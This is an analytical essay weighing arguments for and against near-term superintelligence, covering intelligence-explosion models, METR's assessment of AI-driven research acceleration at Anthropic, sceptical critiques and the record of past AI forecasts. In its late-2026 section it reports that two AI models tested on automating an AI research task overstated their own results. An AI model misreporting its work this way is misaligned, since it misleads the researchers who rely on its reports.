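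AI companies now spend a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also have a reason to automate their own research first, since this would give them a large advantage over competitors.

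Having several routes to superintelligence raises the chance of success most if the routes can fail independently. Suppose each of the four routes in *From AGI to ASI* had a 50% chance of success, whatever happened to the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. But all four need advanced chips, investors and legal permission. If there were a 20% chance of an obstacle that blocked every route, such as a ban or a lasting collapse in funding, the overall chance would fall to 0.8 × 94%, or about 75%.

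So the argument from incentives gives good reason to expect that people will build superintelligence if they can, and that one company's mistake is unlikely to prevent it. The argument is much weaker against obstacles that affect everyone. It also assumes that at least one route works, but more funding won't help if superintelligence is physically impossible or too hard for people to work out how to build.

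### Whether and when

MIRI also argues that people are better at predicting whether a technology is feasible than when it will arrive. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. Fusion power has seemed twenty years away for the past fifty years. If MIRI is right, someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence will arrive and still have little idea when.

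MIRI takes roughly this position. It wouldn't be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away. It also says that no observation or theory rules out either superintelligence within a year or a long delay while researchers look for a new approach. MIRI doesn't expect this uncertainty to clear up gradually, because AI may cross thresholds suddenly. For example, humans and chimpanzees have broadly similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft.

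The historical record may make predictions about whether a technology will come look more accurate than they are. A prediction that something will come eventually, unlike one with a date, can only be proved right or remain open. Most physicists think fusion power is feasible, for example, and fifty years of missed dates have never counted as refuting that view. Experts also make mistakes about feasibility. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and a reactor sustained a chain reaction nine years later.

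The argument is still useful because it shows that uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive doesn't justify equal doubt about whether it will. But confidence that it will arrive has to come from evidence that it is feasible, which the argument doesn't provide. Birds showed the Wrights that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but there is no natural example of superintelligence.

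### How AI could speed up its own development

Even if the arguments so far are right, superintelligence could take centuries. Chan and colleagues examine a mechanism that could bring it much sooner. As AI gets better at AI research, it adds to the research workforce, which then produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

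The first round of this loop could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one benchmark, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per day, OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that models as good as top human researchers would need about as much computing power as today's models, which can't yet do all of the work.

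A larger workforce doesn't guarantee that progress keeps speeding up, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling all the research ever done on the software would make it about 2.8 times as good (2^1.5). Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at the same exponential rate if *r* equals 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

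Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality *A* as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is research effort, λ describes how much extra effort adds, β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *r* is the ratio λ/β. Under full automation, they assume that *E* grows in proportion to *A*, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

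In the simplest version, λ is 1, so twice the effort produces twice the progress at any given moment. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 79% as long at *r* = 1.5 and about 119% as long at *r* = 0.8. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training.

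| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.4 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 9.0 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 21.4 months | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 9.2 years | 3.8 years | 1.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. Progress continues even at *r* = 0.8, but those ten doublings take more than five times as long as at *r* = 1.5. A modest difference in *r* therefore separates an intelligence explosion from a gradual slowdown.

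The available estimates favour an explosion. Chan and colleagues take them from an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. On these numbers, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

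But the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so *r* could well be below 1 in two of them. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting the people who published papers. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years they studied. If it produced some of the gains that the analysis credits to researchers, the true *r* is lower. The estimates also leave out most of the improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

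The model also can't hold forever, because with *r* fixed at 1.5 it would produce an infinite number of doublings in under 22 months. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their projection also leaves out obstacles such as limited computing power and slow training runs. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could keep accelerating at all.

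If the argument is sound, it supports the claim that superintelligence would quickly follow AI that can do all AI research. Forecasting a date also requires estimating when that research will be fully automated. Anthropic has reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. This share grew quickly, but the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

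### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, the feedback argument rested mostly on theory and old data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has now tested part of it at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate.

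METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and shortened their forecasts as a result. According to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was more confident in ruling out one alternative explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training.

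The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that reasonable alternatives to METR's analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

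Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The 80% is therefore an informed guess that readers have to take largely on trust. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, which makes it easier to trust, but it depends on them for access.

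A new training method can also speed up progress, without AI doing much of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models produced a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models probably can't explain all of METR's result, because Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, well within METR's earlier period.

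Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the report, argues that for overall progress to double in speed, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from both software and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

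This calculation suggests that AI is already extremely useful to researchers, but also that making them ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress. An intelligence explosion would need the speed-up to keep growing. If Anthropic stayed at twice its earlier rate, it would make ten years of progress in five. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent this, but it reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" that this could soon change.

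### The missing premises

Each of these arguments could be sound without making superintelligence near-certain. The table shows what each one would establish and what else would have to be true for superintelligence to be near-certain.

| Argument | What it establishes if sound | Further premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | Superintelligence is possible | People can find a way to build it |
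| Chalmers | Superintelligence will come within centuries, absent defeaters | Defeaters are very unlikely |
| Builders and routes | The failure of one company or method won't stop the others | At least one route works, and nothing blocks all of them |
| Whether and when | Doubt about the date needn't mean doubt about arrival | Independent evidence that superintelligence is feasible |
| Feedback | Fully automated research would speed up while *r* stayed above 1 | AI can take over all the research, and *r* stays high enough for long enough |
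| METR's assessment | AI is already speeding up progress at one leading company | The speed-up compounds and extends beyond well-specified tasks |

The no-ceiling argument is that superintelligence is possible, and the number of builders makes it more likely that someone will find a way to build it. METR's evidence makes full automation of research more plausible. Together, these arguments make a strong case that continued development would eventually produce superintelligence. The case for any particular date is weaker, because it also depends on the premises about automation and *r*. None of the arguments can show that development will continue, which depends on wars, governments and what people decide to build.

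## What are the reasons to doubt it?

The critics with the strongest arguments mostly accept that machines could match human intelligence. They doubt that AI would then quickly surpass us by improving itself, or that the result would be as capable as believers expect. Other doubts are political, since a treaty or a war could stop development before AI reached superintelligence.

### Good ideas get harder to find

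In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Someone could agree with him and still expect superintelligence to arrive slowly.

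Thorstad's main argument is that research gets harder as it goes on. Early researchers make the easy discoveries, and their successors need more effort for each new one. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced over forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate, but only because the industry spent far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are hard no matter who is looking for them.

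Even if research productivity falls, progress can still accelerate if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance. In Thorstad's own example, if chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of capacity, which puts *r* at around 5 even though research productivity was collapsing. That figure is somewhat high for a software loop, which would add only labour, because the effort in chips included spending on equipment as well as people. Still, falling productivity doesn't by itself put *r* below 1. The estimates for AI software are much lower than 5 and very uncertain, so Thorstad could still be right about AI.

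He also argues that huge increases in computing power have led to only modest increases in ability. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but nobody thinks computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

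Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited believers to find a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. One candidate now is METR's estimate of how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI fails at it half the time. Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. A task that takes twice as long needn't require twice the intelligence, but task length comes closer than transistor counts to measuring how much research AI can do, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

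Thorstad is more persuasive about the published defences of the hypothesis. To support the claim that more intelligent machines would be proportionately better at designing their successors, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

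Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* has more detail. He wrote the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes the growth rate proportional to the square of intelligence. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He supported the assumption with the steady doubling of computing power, which he took to be the result of roughly constant effort, but the chip figures show that this effort had risen enormously.

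Newer defences avoid this mistake. The model used by Chan and colleagues lets ideas get harder to find and still produces an explosion when *r* is above 1. METR's assessment of Anthropic is also a much more recent observation than Turing. But it too covers only one part of the curve, so Thorstad's general warning applies to it. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted world population to an accelerating curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the UN projections that Thorstad cites have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Accelerating growth in AI will level off too, but it matters whether that happens before or after superintelligence, and the population example gives no evidence either way.

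### Experiments, data and time

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they name four frictions that work against it. These are the diminishing returns that Thorstad stresses, the computing power that experiments need, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. They discuss a shortage of data separately.

A company could copy its AI researchers millions of times, but it would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how large the tests have to be. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, which finds that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem on their own, because they would reduce the computing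 power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those predictions. They call the evidence mixed. Data on how companies divide their computing power could settle the question, but most of it is private.

Developers have relied heavily on internet text as training data, and it is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are already better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by having models attempt problems, checking the answers automatically, and training on the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program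 and quickly measure the effect, but it suits biology less well because experiments are slow and expensive. A data shortage might therefore leave the feedback loop of AI improving AI intact, but produce AI that is superhuman at mathematics and AI research and not at medicine.

The argument about tasks that resist automation is partly arithmetic. Thorstad takes it from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole process becomes

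1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 90%, it can never be more than ten times as fast, however large *s* becomes. By the same formula, the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed largely by itself in August could make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

But a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks, which Chan and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion. Bottlenecks would prevent one only if the tasks that resist automation made up a fairly large share of the work and continued to do so. Chan and colleagues also cite an economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest. Epoch AI's *Toward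 an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes a start by listing over sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but the ratings are its researchers' own judgements.

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. If every generation of AI had to wait for such a run, there could be at most about four generations a year, no matter how fast the researchers thought. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its initial training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time either approach can save. Overall, they think automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

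### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence isn't a single scale on which anyone could rank a mouse, a person and a machine, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always used tools to increase their power. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the climate. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

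They think few real tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people and a human partner can do little better than defer to the computer. In some areas, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

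*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, answers the charge of incoherence with a joke from a 2017 paper, which used the same reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length, weight or volume. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure, and an AI could be more intelligent in the same way. This seems right. The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale anyway, because it compares machines with the best humans task by task. The comparison is also with humans working without AI's help. The remaining objection is an empirical claim about how many tasks resemble chess, where machines surpass the best humans. If forecasting, persuasion and many other tasks don't, AI could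 surpass every mathematician and still fall short of superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. AI also learns slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because they couldn't safely learn through millions of crashes.

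The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the keenest users, not the most cautious. In its scenario the users who matter most are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their latest models for research. It adds that teenagers learn to drive within months, so self-driving cars took decades more because AI learned inefficiently from experience than because of any limit set by the outside world. Slow adoption is in any case weak evidence about whether superintelligence will exist, since a company could build it years before hospitals or courts made much use of it. The argument counts against superintelligence only where AI needs long practice in the world to acquire a skill.

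In July 2026, Narayanan restated the position in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition matters because recursive self-improvement is exactly what believers predict. The AI Futures Project would also dispute the word "discontinuity", since its forecasts show a smooth curve that becomes very steep rather than a sudden jump.

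This position may still allow for substantial progress towards superintelligence, even without a fast loop. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual path from current systems to something very similar to AGI over the next few decades. On that reading, he and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about when this will happen.

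### Signs of a slow loop in late 2026

If AI were already improving itself quickly, it should be able to discover better ways of training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Lynette Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of this. The researchers chose a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find an equally good improvement. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

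These percentages come from a single invention, so they aren't estimates of how much AI research machines can do. But other tests showed the same weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two cases in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

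AI does much better when a computer can check the answer. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar gain, in which an AI system made a piece of AlphaFold's code over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". Good execution can speed up research a great deal, but if AI can't also supply new ideas, people will still have to, and their pace would limit the loop.

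The evidence from Google DeepMind seems mixed. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch, which publishes AI-related forecasts, said the model's documentation lists two company thresholds as not reached, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch gave about a 30% chance that the company would report crossing one of them by late 2027.

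Then, at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains, as Omar Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. This doesn't strictly conflict with the October findings, because AI could contribute a large part of each improvement while the rate of improvement stays the same, just as chip-makers needed eighteen times the research effort merely to keep up their old pace. Things may also have changed in the intervening weeks. The October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an impression and leads a company that benefits from being seen as ahead. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a similar suspicion about Anthropic,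 which was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's assessment came out.

So by late 2026 there was reasonable evidence of acceleration at Anthropic and little at DeepMind. The evidence on OpenAI is less clear, although Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that in November the company gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement. None of this rules out a fast loop in 2027. The tests show what AI couldn't yet do, and some of the models tested were already out of date when the results appeared.

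### Treaties, wars and deliberate halts

Chalmers's "defeaters" include political obstacles. MIRI's *The Problem* says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe it predicts, so even some of the people most confident about the technology don't regard superintelligence as inevitable.

A halt is also more plausible than it used to be. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and to prepare ways of verifying an international agreement. The newsletter *6/4* quotes Anthropic as saying that if it were possible to slow development effectively, doing so "would likely be a good thing". Conflict could also cause a halt. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might take pre-emptive action if it feared a rival's intelligence explosion, and a war that destroyed the main chip factories would set every company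 back.

A halt would have to last to prevent superintelligence. A global ban with a 10% chance of failing in each decade would have a 59% chance of lasting fifty years, but only a 35% chance of lasting a century. Enforcement could also get harder. If researchers kept finding more efficient training methods, a group would need fewer chips each year to build the same forbidden system, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres. Halts are therefore a strong reason to doubt superintelligence by 2035 and a weaker one to doubt that it will ever come, unless the ban is unusually durable or a catastrophe ends advanced technology for good.

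The technical and political risks are also linked. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could raise someone's credence that superintelligence is technically close, but it would also frighten governments, which could lower that person's credence that anyone will permit it.

### Wrong about speed or wrong about direction?

Believers expect AI to automate AI research, produce superintelligence and transform the world, all within a few years. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that the strongest technical objections show, at most, that believers are wrong about the speed and scale of these changes, rather than their direction, and that none of these objections is conclusive.

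Diminishing returns are clearly an objection about speed. In the simplest version of Chan and colleagues' model, if research is fully automated and *r* = 0.8, software improves roughly in proportion to the fourth power of time. That is far from an explosion, but it has no upper limit. Scarce computing power and long training runs also delay progress without reversing it, as do tasks that resist automation, since people can keep doing them. Slow adoption is also an objection about speed, mostly the speed at which AI changes society.

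Objections about scale are more serious than Williams's distinction suggests, because superintelligence is defined by scale. If each year's improvement in AI were half as large as the last, AI would improve forever, but its total gain would never reach twice that of the first year. Believers would be right that AI keeps improving but could still be wrong that superintelligence is coming. Physical limits might keep AI short of superintelligence if they were only slightly above the human level, though we have no particular reason to expect them there. A lasting shortage of data in fields such as biology is a more plausible obstacle. A system that greatly surpassed people at mathematics but not at most other things wouldn't be superintelligent, though Williams would describe this result as a more uneven superintelligence than believers expect.

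Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they dispute the scale of the resulting advantage. They deny that this increase will lead to machines that far outperform humans who use AI.

A lasting halt is different, because it would stop AI from moving in that direction at all. This doesn't refute Williams, because he was discussing scepticism about the technology.

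## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Many objections to superintelligence are in effect predictions that AI will improve more slowly than believers expect, and people have been predicting AI progress by specific dates for seventy years. Confident forecasters were usually wrong in the early decades, but since 2022 cautious forecasters have made the larger mistakes, at least about what AI can do. A fair comparison has to count a forecast that is ten years too late as just as wrong as one that is ten years too early, and take into account any probability the forecaster gave.

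### Early dates for human-level AI

In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* collects these and other failures, but because it lists only failures, it can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

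For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala took a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, and picked out the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

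Some early rationalists were more confident still. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written before July 2000, Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 and thought 2005 would be better. He made an actual forecast in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where he told a mailing list that his range for the singularity went up to 2020 and that 2025 was "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the necessary AI himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is a fair request about something he wrote at 21, but he was nearly certain of the prediction and it was clearly wrong.

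Other old forecasts are still open. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 range for the singularity, which runs until 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted it for the late 2020s. The project thinks these forecasts, which were based on estimates of the brain's computing power, have held up surprisingly well. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and Legg and Kurzweil haven't yet been proved right, though they have kept their date as it approached instead of pushing it back.

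In a short study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether past hype about AI should make people discount newer forecasts. Anyone who discounted them heavily in the years that followed would have forecast poorly.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. One was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The others were scores on benchmarks for competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and understanding long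 texts (QuALITY).

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress on every measure, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts, from about 2 to 1 for QuALITY to nearly 4 to 1 for the Olympiad. The four results aren't independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models drove all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts. It is safer to treat the results as one large surprise than as four.

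Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about climate technology, and their forecasts were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The superforecasters' habit of caution was therefore sensible, although it failed badly on AI.

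The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks. The tournament's most relevant question, whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is still open. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Forecasts made since 2024

More recent forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, followed by AI experts. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic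 to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The worst forecasts were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Williams notes that AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

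Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected anything the leaders predicted within six months to take six to eighteen. That is generous, since something that takes eighteen months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, it counted only the Olympiad gold medal as a success. The four misses were that radiologists would become obsolete (Hinton), that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive), that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Altman), and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).

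Five predictions chosen for their boldness are a small and biased sample, and the ledger gives no credit for a forecast that comes true a few months late. Even so, Musk's prediction, the closest of the five to a forecast of superintelligence, was wrong. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, and even people who underestimated the technology could be right about that.

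### "What 2026 Looks Like"

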